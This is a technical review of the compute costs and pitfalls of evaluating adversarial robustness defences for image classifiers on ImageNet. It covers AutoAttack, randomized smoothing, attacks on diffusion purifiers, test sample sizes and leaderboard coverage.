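Free training had the lowest clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet of any method except NuAT. GAT, FGSM-PCO and NuAT were among the better methods on CIFAR-10 but ranked at the bottom on Tiny-ImageNet, so a good result on 32-pixel images is weak evidence that a method will work on larger ones.

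The benchmark also hides some failures because it selects the best version of each network by PGD accuracy. Robust accuracy usually collapses to zero in plain FGSM training, yet the method scores 37.3% on CIFAR-10 here. Wong and colleagues got a similar score by stopping such a run early, so the benchmark probably reports the network from just before its collapse. FGSM with a random start averages a respectable 43.1% on CIFAR-10, but its standard deviation is 5.3 points, so a user who trains only once might get a much weaker network.

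Pan and Yao don't state the perturbation budget or the GPU model, so their times are useful as ratios between methods, not as absolute measurements. They also helped develop LIET and the three UAP methods, which take four of the top six places on Tiny-ImageNet. The shared code is public, so others can check whether every rival method got equally good settings.

### The memory that stored perturbations need

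Several methods in the benchmark used far more memory than PGD training. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB and FGSM-MEP-CS 21.2 GB, compared with about 4.6 GB for most others. FGSM-PGI starts each single-step attack from gradient information saved from earlier in training. This is a better starting point than random noise, but it requires storing data for every training image.

Storing one set of perturbations for the 98,000 Tiny-ImageNet training images as 32-bit numbers takes 4.8 GB. FGSM-PGI, FGSM-PCO and FGSM-MEP-CS use additional memory equal to two to four sets of perturbations on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao don't explain the 21.2 GB, but stored perturbations would account for it.

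On ImageNet-1k at 224 pixels, a single set of perturbations, one per training image, would take up about 770 GB, or 190 GB with 8-bit numbers. No GPU in these studies could hold it, so a program would have to keep the perturbations in main memory or on disk, move them with every batch, and line them up with the random crops, which change each epoch. The UAP methods avoid most of this storage and work because they start from perturbations that many images share. They reached 18.9% to 19.2% on Tiny-ImageNet with at most 0.04 GB more memory than plain single-step training.

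## What does it cost to test a defence properly on ImageNet?

Testing an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with AutoAttack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes roughly 43 hours on one consumer GPU, about an eighth of the compute needed to train the network. Larger and more robust networks take much longer, and defences that do most of their computation at test time can take days to test on a few hundred images. Researchers often save compute by testing fewer images, which only makes the result less certain, or by running shorter attacks, which can make a defence look far better than it is.

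### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if four different attacks all fail on it. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein fixed every setting in advance, so nobody can weaken the test by tuning it badly.

The first attack, APGD-CE, is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. It takes 100 steps and uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, then continues from the best point so far.

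Cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. Suppose the three highest class scores are 10, 7 and 4, and the 10 belongs to the correct class. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1. The gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The second attack, APGD-T, therefore uses a loss based on a ratio of score differences. Its simplest form is

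$$-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, whether or not the scores are multiplied by 100. APGD-T uses a variant that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

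The third attack, FAB-T, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between the correct class and a target class. It also takes 100 steps for each of nine targets. A version without targets would need gradients for every class at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet.

The last one, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake, using up to 5,000 forward passes.

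According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), each FAB step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and each run ends with three more forward passes. An APGD step takes one of each. If an input-only backward pass again counts as one forward pass, an image that survives everything costs:

| Attack | Runs × steps | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
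|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 1 × 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD-T | 9 × 100 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 9 × 100 | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All four | | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

A timing from another kind of defence gives an estimate of how long these passes take. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) ran a ResNet-50 on about 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image in 110 seconds, or roughly 910 forward passes per second. At that speed, testing one surviving image takes 10.7 seconds. If every image survived, testing 5,000 images would take 49 million passes and 15 hours, and testing 50,000 would take 486 million passes and just over six days.

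### Why robust networks take longer to test

In practice, many images don't go through every attack. AutoAttack's public code skips images that the network already misclassifies, runs its attacks in order on the rest, and stops attacking an image once one succeeds.

An undefended ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, and APGD-CE normally breaks all of these, so the average is about 150 passes per test image. Croce and Hein also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a public code library on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. It classified 63.4% of the clean images correctly and 31.0% under APGD-CE, so fewer than a third went on to the longer attacks. Its final robust accuracy was 27.6%, and the average comes to about 2,800 passes per image.

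| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Passes per test image | FLOPs for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76% | 0% | 150 | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 63.4% | 27.6% | 2,800 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| AdvXL's ViT-g/14, at 224 pixels | 83.9% | 71.0% | 6,900 | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The ViT-g/14 needs more passes than a ResNet-50 because the attack fails on more of its images, and each pass takes about 65 times as much arithmetic. Testing it on 5,000 images takes about twice as much compute as Salman and colleagues used to train their ResNet-50. Testing it on the full validation set would take ten times as much, but that is still only about 6% of the compute used to train the ViT-g/14.

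FAB-T and Square Attack account for 79% of the passes on a surviving image. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, they lowered robust accuracy only from 27.7% to 27.6%, so it would have been reasonable to omit them to save compute, but omitting them would be a mistake when testing an unfamiliar kind of defence. One CIFAR-10 defence in the same study made the network's output jump abruptly as the image changed, which makes gradients much less informative. Against that defence, APGD-T left 32.3% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack left only 20.4%.

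### What short attacks miss

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained ImageNet networks with a two-step attack and deliberately altered labels. A ResNet-50 took about two days on eight GPUs. They tested their networks at 16/255, with the attack either free to cause any mistake or aimed at a randomly chosen class, and compared them with the ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues had trained on 128 GPUs:

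| Network | Any mistake, 10 steps | Any mistake, 100 steps | Random class, 10 steps | Random class, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang's ResNet-50 | 14.9% | 4.0% | 45.8% | 24.5% |
| Wang and Zhang's ResNet-152 | 19.8% | 7.4% | 46.5% | 26.6% |
| Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 | 17.1% | 7.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% |

The ResNet-50 seemed to withstand about one attack in seven when the attack ran for 10 steps, but it withstood only one in 25 at 100 steps. Of the two ResNet-152s, Wang and Zhang's was 2.7 points ahead under the 10-step attack without a target, but the two tied at 100 steps. With random target classes, Xie and colleagues' lead grew from 6 points at 10 steps to 15 at 100.

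Running 10 attack steps instead of 100 saves little time. At 910 passes per second, attacking all 50,000 images with a ResNet-50 takes about 18 minutes for 10 steps and three hours for 100. Wang and Zhang published results for both attacks, so readers could see the drop in accuracy.

Adding steps to an attack doesn't always expose a weak defence. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang attacked their best network with 1,000 steps, and it still classified 59.3% of images correctly, hardly less than after 200. When Croce and Hein tested two of Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 networks with only 100 steps per run, accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% and 58.6% to 26.9% and 29.4%. Accuracy under APGD-CE alone was 69.6% and 59.1%, so the new loss with its nine targets was the crucial change.

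Testing with AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks without random components. For 13 of them, it was more than 10 points lower. For the code library's ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was nearly 6 points below the reported 33.4%.

Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for adversarial logit pairing, but the defence did much worse in later tests. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) first used the defence's own test code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy considerably. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until the loss stopped changing.

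At 16/255, attacks aimed at random classes left 0.6% of images correctly classified and produced the chosen class in 98.6% of cases. Under attacks without a target, accuracy was 0.1%, compared with about 0% for an ordinary network, so the defence did little except increase the number of steps an attacker needed. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that the defence sometimes made it bumpier and lower close to the image. Gradient-based attacks then progressed more slowly but usually succeeded.

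Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the networks they had released, but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased ones. The 0.6% was therefore not measured on the networks that produced the 27.9%. Still, the 27.9% claim has little support left, because others can test the defence only on the released networks, where it fails.

A 1,000-step attack takes 2,000 passes per image, or about 2.2 seconds for a ResNet-50 at the speed above. Testing 1,000 images this way would take well under an hour, whereas Kannan and colleagues trained for six days on 53 GPUs.

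### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no attack at all, but it replaces the attack with an even larger number of forward passes, one for each noisy copy of the image. If p is the true probability of the most common answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, then no change with an l2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so a p of 0.84 gives a radius of about one σ. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. The program estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit in the formula.

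This lower limit explains the cost. Even if all n noisy copies get the same answer, p might be slightly below 1. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee, which limits the radius to σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). For σ = 0.25, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the limits are:

| Noisy copies per image | Approximate time for a ResNet-50 | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 0.38 |
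| 1,000 | 1.1 seconds | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 11 seconds | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 110 seconds | 0.95 |

Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They certified 500 ImageNet images, which takes about 15 hours for each noise level. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take 64 days for each noise level.

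A prediction without a guarantee needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the classifier got 65% of clean images right, but it gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. That share fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and to 1% with 10,000. A user who wants more reliable predictions therefore needs more computation for every image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time for prediction and certification the main weakness of the method.

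The best smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5. This guarantee covers only a small region. Changing all 150,528 colour values by 4/255 gives an l2 length of about 6.1, whereas a radius of 0.5 allows each value to change by only about a third of 1/255 if all change equally.

Unlike a short attack, using few noisy copies of each image makes a network look less robust, because it yields a smaller certified radius. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports ImageNet results at 64 by 64 pixels with 1,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of the number in the competing studies, because compute was limited. Its method still performed better than the others, and the smaller number of copies is very unlikely to have helped it.

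### Attacking a purifier

Purification cleans each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*), adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step. There must be enough noise to mask the attacker's change, but not so much that it erases the object. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defence isn't tied to one kind of attack. Under AutoAttack on ImageNet, the paper reports robust accuracy up to 7.7 points higher than with adversarial training.

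The attacker changes the original pixels, but the classifier receives only the purified ones. The purifier therefore removes much of what an attack on the classifier alone adds. To find changes that survive, the attacker has to backpropagate through the classifier and then through every denoising step. DiffPure takes about 100 such steps on CIFAR-10 with the settings given in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023).

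The obvious way to do this, keeping the intermediate results of every step, takes too much memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking only five denoising steps required up to 25 GB for a 2 GB diffusion model that works on 256-pixel images. If memory keeps growing at that rate, 100 steps would need over 450 GB.

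Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. Memory stays constant, but numerical errors make the gradient approximate.
- *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* replaces the purifier, during the attack only, with one that takes fewer and larger steps. For DiffPure, the steps are five times as large.
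- BPDA, an older method, runs the real purifier forwards but treats it in the backward pass as if it had left the image unchanged.
- Gradient checkpointing saves only the image after each denoising step. In the backward pass it recomputes one step at a time, so it gives the exact gradient for a little memory and more time.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used checkpointing to test diffusion purifiers and an older type that cleans images with an energy-based model. On the energy-based defence, the standard method ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps. Checkpointing handled all 1,500 steps with constant GPU memory, at twice the time per step. Their attacks left far fewer images correctly classified than approximate ones:

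| Defence and classifier | Approximate method | Accuracy under approximate attack | Accuracy with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | adjoint | 40.9% | 22% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | adjoint | 44.4% | 34% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | adjoint | 70.6% | 42.8% |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | BPDA | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Energy-based, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | BPDA | 49.8% | 6.1% |

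The adjoint figures come from Nie and colleagues, who tested different images. Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images. Undefended accuracy on them was 90%, well above the usual level for a ResNet-50, so they were probably easier than average, which makes the low robust accuracy more convincing. With 100 images the margin of error is 8 to 9 points, so the ResNet-50's 19-point drop is clear, but the WideResNet's 10-point drop is less certain. The 22% is also below the 27.6% accuracy of the code library's adversarially trained ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, so DiffPure's reported advantage may be a deficit.

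Random noise further increases the computation needed for the test. The same image can be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so Du and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20 purifications at each attack step. On ImageNet they used 50 attack steps, so they had to run the purifier forwards and backwards 1,000 times for each image. With 100 denoising steps, and counting the recomputation, that comes to about 300,000 passes through a diffusion model. AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes through a classifier for an image that survives it. Du and colleagues say that a 100-step attack on such defences can take several days.

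Randomness can also make a defence look too weak. If a purified image has a 2% chance of being misclassified on any one run, it has an 87% chance of being misclassified at least once in 100 runs. A test that stops at the first failure would then count the attack as successful. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed for diffusion purifiers and reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9%. Du and colleagues reran that attack, saved the attacked images and purified each one 50 times. By that measure, 61.6% were still correctly classified. Checking saved images is also much faster than repeating the attack. For the energy-based defence, it took 27 seconds per image instead of 13 minutes.

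AutoAttack's version for random defences may not be strong enough to test diffusion purification. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) notes that it was sometimes less effective against DiffPure than the standard version, and uses PGD with exact, averaged gradients instead. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, describes earlier tests of DiffPure as insufficient even after others had introduced checkpointing, and stresses that attacks need enough steps and samples. A proper test therefore needs exact gradients, but these are not enough if the attack is too short.

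### Defences that optimise the image

Some defences run an optimisation on each incoming image, for example to make it look more natural to a diffusion model. One step with step size η and an objective ℓ changes the image from x₀ to

$$x_1=x_0-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x_0)$$

An attacker wants to know how x₁ responds to a change in x₀. For a single colour value, this derivative is 1 − ηℓ″(x₀), which itself contains a second derivative. If η is 0.1 and ℓ″ is 9, it equals 0.1, so the step shrinks the attacker's change to a tenth of its size. An attacker who ignores the second derivative uses 1 instead, as if the change survived in full. In a real image, the defence shrinks changes in some directions and not in others, and this attacker can't tell which.

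The attacker thus needs double backpropagation, as does a defender who trains with an input-gradient penalty, and needs it for every optimisation step. The same is true of attacking the energy-based purifier, because each of its 1,500 steps follows a gradient. Du and colleagues tested a version with a smooth activation function, presumably because the second derivatives of functions like ReLU carry too little information.

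Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested a representative selection of these methods with attacks adapted to each. None was significantly better than a robust network without the extra optimisation. Some even weakened the underlying network while adding computation to every prediction.

Newer versions use diffusion models. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) compare the image at each optimisation step with two or three versions denoised at different noise levels. They report better robustness than earlier purifiers, but also found that attacks that do not follow the gradients through the optimisation can severely inflate such results. They also describe recent work in which smooth, low-frequency changes designed to be hard to see can defeat standard diffusion purifiers almost entirely, though these differ from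 the small, independent pixel changes that most ImageNet tests allow. Their method is new, and its results need the same kind of independent testing that undermined earlier ones.

### How many images are enough?

A test on n randomly chosen images gives an estimate of robust accuracy, p, with a 95% margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when p is near 50%. The last column uses the average of 2,800 passes for the adversarially trained ResNet-50:

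| Test images | Margin near 50% accuracy | AutoAttack time for the ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 5 minutes |
| 512 | ±4.3 points | 26 minutes |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 51 minutes |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 4.3 hours |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | 43 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. Testing a ResNet-50 on 5,000 images is easily practical, but testing a diffusion purifier that needs an hour per image would take three weeks on one GPU, even with only 512 images.

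Comparing two defences on different images makes the uncertainty larger, because both estimates have their own sampling error. With 1,000 images each and accuracies near 50%, the margin on the difference is 4.4 points. Testing both on the same images reduces it. Some photographs are easy for both networks and some are hard for both, and these have no effect on the difference. Only the images on which the two disagree matter. If a is the share that only the first network classifies correctly under attack, and b the share that only the second does, the margin on their difference is

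$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 6% of images are classified correctly only by the first network and 4% only by the second, so the first is 2 points better. If both networks are tested on the same 1,000 images, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.0 points, compared with 4.4 if each is tested on a different 1,000. With 5,000 shared images it is 0.9, small enough to establish the difference. Testing the networks on different images would take about five times as many for the same precision. How many images this saves depends on how often the networks disagree, which papers rarely report, although anyone with the results for each image can calculate it.

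Testing on more images doesn't correct for a weak attack. Testing Wang and Zhang's ResNet-50 with a 10-step attack on all 50,000 images takes at most a million passes and gives an accuracy of 14.9%, with a margin of error of only 0.3 points. A 100-step attack on 5,000 random images takes the same number of passes. It would give an accuracy of about 4%, with a margin of error of 0.5 points. That accuracy is far outside the first test's margin of error.

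## Which defences drop out of ImageNet comparisons because of cost?

Some ImageNet comparisons leave out multi-step adversarial training because it needed more computation than the researchers had available. The main public leaderboard leaves out defences that need a lot of computation at test time, partly because attacking them takes too much computation. Researchers don't explain other omissions, and it is only a plausible guess that computation was the reason.

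### Baselines that researchers say they couldn't afford

On CIFAR-10, Finlay and Oberman compared their gradient penalty with two networks trained on seven-step PGD. On ImageNet, they compared it only with an undefended network and left out multi-step adversarial training, citing its long training time.

Finlay and Oberman's ordinary ImageNet run took 20.3 hours on four consumer GPUs. By the 2K+3 count, three-step training would have taken about 61 hours and seven-step training about 115 hours, which is about 3.5 times as long as the defence they wanted to test. Free training would have been a faster baseline, since Shafahi and colleagues had needed less than 50 hours per run on four GPUs. Finlay and Oberman mention that work as a sign that the obstacle might be overcome, but they didn't run free training themselves.

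The gap weakens one of their conclusions, that the penalty scales to ImageNet and is competitive with adversarial training. They compared it with adversarial training only on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet networks used the l2 penalty, which had no well-matched competitor even on CIFAR-10. With the stronger l2 penalty, an attacker needed an average change of 0.81 to fool the network, compared with 0.74 for the better adversarially trained network. But that network had been trained against l-infinity attacks, a different kind from those used in the test.

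*Generalist++* compares its method with 12 earlier ones on CIFAR-10 but only two on ImageNet, standard adversarial training and Wong and colleagues' single-step training. It notes that high computational cost has limited adversarial training on large datasets, and it gives the same reason for using three attack steps instead of ten. These are the robust accuracies under l-infinity AutoAttack:

| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | Best other earlier method | Best Generalist variant |
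|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.4% | 48.3% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 46.1% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 28.1% | 39.8% |

In the first row, Generalist beat standard adversarial training by 1.9 points, but an earlier method called RMC beat Generalist by 2.1 points. Generalist would have come first if standard adversarial training had been the only baseline. On the WideResNet, four of the 12 earlier methods were more robust than standard adversarial training, and none of the four appears in the ImageNet comparison. The ImageNet results therefore show a small gain over standard adversarial training, but not whether Generalist would beat its strongest competitors there.

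Debenedetti and colleagues left ImageNet out of their scaling study altogether because they considered it impractical.

### Gaps without a stated reason

Pan and Yao don't explain why the FastAT Benchmark stops at Tiny-ImageNet, but their published times allow a rough estimate of what ImageNet would have required. Training each of the 20 methods once on Tiny-ImageNet took about 80 GPU-hours in total, so three runs of each took about 240. ImageNet-1k has 13 times as many training images. The usual ImageNet version of a ResNet-18 shrinks the image early, so it might process an image about as fast as their network processes a Tiny-ImageNet image. The whole benchmark would then take around 3,100 GPU-hours. With the Tiny-ImageNet network unchanged, the additional pixels would raise this to about 38,000.

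Singh and colleagues used around 20,000 GPU-hours for their ImageNet study, so a well-equipped group could manage the lower figure. The computing and programming required may still be the reason, especially since several methods in the benchmark store a perturbation for every training image and would need new code to work on ImageNet.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) measured how accuracy falls as one optimisation-based attack gets longer, using up to 40 iterations on CIFAR-10 but only up to 20 on ImageNet. Saving computation would explain the lower limit, but there may have been another reason, because the study used 100 iterations of the same attack for another set of graphs, with no mention of a lower number for ImageNet.

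### RobustBench's admission rules

RobustBench accepts a defence only if it meets three conditions. Croce and colleagues give these reasons for them:

| Condition | Reason | Examples of excluded defences |
|---|---|---|
| The input gradient is generally not zero | Gradient-based attacks get no direction, attacks without gradients are weaker, and workarounds need tailoring to each defence | Rounding colour values to a few levels |
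| The forward pass has no randomness | Gradients become noisy, averaging them may not be enough, and the answer for one image can change between runs | Randomized smoothing, DiffPure |
| The forward pass has no optimisation loop | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attacks usually need hand-made losses | TARO, energy-based purifiers |

Only the last reason concerns computation, specifically how much is needed to attack the defence. Croce and colleagues run the standard evaluation of each submitted network themselves, so they would have to supply the computing power for these attacks. They prioritised reliable results over accepting every kind of defence, and acknowledge that excluding some may bias the leaderboard.

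DiffPure's reported ImageNet accuracy with a ResNet-50 roughly halved under an attack with exact gradients, which suggests that the caution was justified. A leaderboard that had accepted the original figure would probably have ranked DiffPure too high.

This argument doesn't apply to randomized smoothing, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. Croce and colleagues make the same distinction in the project's documentation, saying that defences that break the rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder, except for those with provable guarantees. They also accept provably robust networks, but the ban on randomness still excludes smoothing, so the project can't be used to compare it with adversarial training on ImageNet.

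None of RobustBench's rules concerns training cost, so defences with second-order terms are eligible. In late 2020, RobustBench listed CURE at 38.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and local linearity regularisation at 52.8%. Such a defence can still be missing from an ImageNet ranking, because someone has to train the network on ImageNet before it can be ranked.

### Fewer entries for ImageNet

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 186 robust networks on RobustBench:

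| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 |

CIFAR-10 thus has more than three times as many l-infinity entries as ImageNet. These counts are the latest available, but they leave out most recent defences. The newest networks in them date from 2024, and RobustBench's code was last changed on 31 March 2025, according to a September 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

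The compute needed for training probably explains much of the difference between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards, but the CIFAR-10 leaderboard also started earlier. In late 2020 it already ranked 46 networks by robustness to l-infinity attacks, including one undefended network, while the site had no ImageNet leaderboard.

### Do rankings carry over from small images?

The missing results matter more because methods may rank differently on ImageNet than on small images. Pan and Yao write that rankings in their benchmark are "broadly preserved" across datasets, but that some methods get much worse on the harder ones. The most extreme case is NuAT, which penalises inconsistent outputs for nearby images. Its AutoAttack accuracy was the second highest on CIFAR-10 (50.10%) but the lowest on CIFAR-100 (14.41%) and Tiny-ImageNet (10.20%).

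Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It equals 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Pan and Yao's AutoAttack results give:

| Datasets compared | Methods | Correlation | Without NuAT |
|---|---|---|---|
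| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 21 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The correlation between the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet is only 0.43, but almost all of the disagreement comes from four methods. NuAT, GAT and FGSM-PCO fell a long way, while ELLE rose because its CIFAR-10 average included a collapsed run. Among the other 16 methods, the correlation is 0.94. That figure is too optimistic as a forecast for a new method, because removing the worst cases after seeing the results is bound to raise the correlation. Still, most methods kept roughly the same place, and four of the top five on CIFAR-10 were also in the top five on Tiny-ImageNet.

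Results on CIFAR-10 were a poor guide to which methods would fail. The standard deviation of NuAT's robust accuracy between runs was only 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 but 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, where the standard deviation of its clean accuracy was 14.4 points.

The ranking on CIFAR-100 predicted the ranking on Tiny-ImageNet much better than the ranking on CIFAR-10 did, although the two CIFAR datasets have images of the same size. The number of classes, or the number of training images per class, may therefore matter more than resolution. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet both have 500 training images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000 and ImageNet-1k has about 1,280. If some methods fail on Tiny-ImageNet because it has too few images per class, they could still work on ImageNet.

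Few experiments in the studies covered here compare the same methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table shows how many points of robust accuracy the first method gained or lost relative to the second:

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | ImageNet at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Free training against PGD training | +1.0 | −4.5 |
| Plain FGSM against FGSM with a random start | −44.0 | +0.7 |
| N-FGSM against FGSM with a random start | +4.7 | +1.2 |
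| Best Generalist variant against standard adversarial training, wide networks | +7.2 | +1.6 |

In the first two rows the order reverses, and in the others the advantage shrinks to about a quarter. The dataset isn't the only possible cause. The perturbation budget on ImageNet is half as large, which by itself makes plain FGSM less likely to collapse, and the networks and schedules differ too. In the first row, the PGD baseline used seven steps on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. Researchers who move from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet usually change all of these at once, so a lead on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to the size of the lead on ImageNet, and sometimes to which defence leads.

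The loss of clean accuracy is also hard to predict. *VanillaBench* compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones of the same architecture. On clean images, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 average is closer to the ImageNet average, although CIFAR-100 was the better guide to the Tiny-ImageNet ranking. Each leaderboard contains different defences, so the similarity between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet averages may be a coincidence.

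### Subsets of ImageNet

Researchers can also reduce ImageNet itself, either by keeping fewer classes or by shrinking the images. The compute figures below assume the same convolutional network and number of epochs:

| Training set | Classes | Training images | Image side (pixels) | Compute relative to ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes at full size | 10 | about 13,000 | 224 | 1/100 |
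| 100 classes at full size | 100 | about 128,000 | 224 | 1/10 |
| All classes, shrunk | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 64 | 1/12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 | 1/160 |

Ten classes are enough to check that a method runs on full-size images, but they make a poor test of robustness. Imagenette, the ten-class subset that Mehrpanah and colleagues used, contains classes that are easy to tell apart, so an attacker has few similar wrong classes to target. ImageNet also has only 50 validation images per class, so ten classes provide 500, and the margin of error near 50% accuracy is 4.4 points. That is larger than the gap between most neighbouring methods in the FastAT Benchmark. A hundred classes provide 5,000 images and a margin of 1.4 points.

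Small subsets can also hide storage requirements that would rule a method out on the full dataset. Stored perturbations would take up about 770 GB for all of ImageNet, but only about 77 GB for 100 classes and 8 GB for ten. A method like FGSM-PGI could therefore run easily on one GPU in a ten-class test but be impractical on the full dataset.

Training on all 1,000 classes at 64 pixels takes about as much compute as training on 100 classes at full size. Pan and Yao's results slightly favour shrinking the images, because the ranking of defences changed more between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where only the classes differ, than between CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the resolution differs too. Shrinking the images also keeps the number of training images per class the same. However, shrunken images are less suitable for measuring time and memory, and they give an attacker only 12,288 colour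 values to change instead of 150,528. Neither substitute can replace a full ImageNet test until someone has compared a varied set of defences on both the substitute and full ImageNet.

### How to read a missing result

A defence may have no ImageNet result because nobody could afford the run, because nobody tried, or because it failed and the researchers didn't publish the result. Only the last reason counts against the defence, and readers usually can't tell which one applies.

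Suppose that half of all new defences would work on ImageNet, and that researchers publish every success but only half of their failures. If they have enough compute to test one defence in ten, 90% of the good defences and 95% of the bad ones will have no published result. A missing result then barely lowers the chance that a defence works, from 50% to 49%. If they have enough compute to test nine in ten, 10% of the good defences and 55% of the bad ones will have no published result, and a missing result lowers the chance to 15%.

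If a defence takes weeks to train or attack, the lack of an ImageNet result is almost no evidence about how well it works, because the computing time needed could explain the gap. For a single-step method, a missing result is a mild warning, since Wong and colleagues' single-step runs on ImageNet took only 12 hours.

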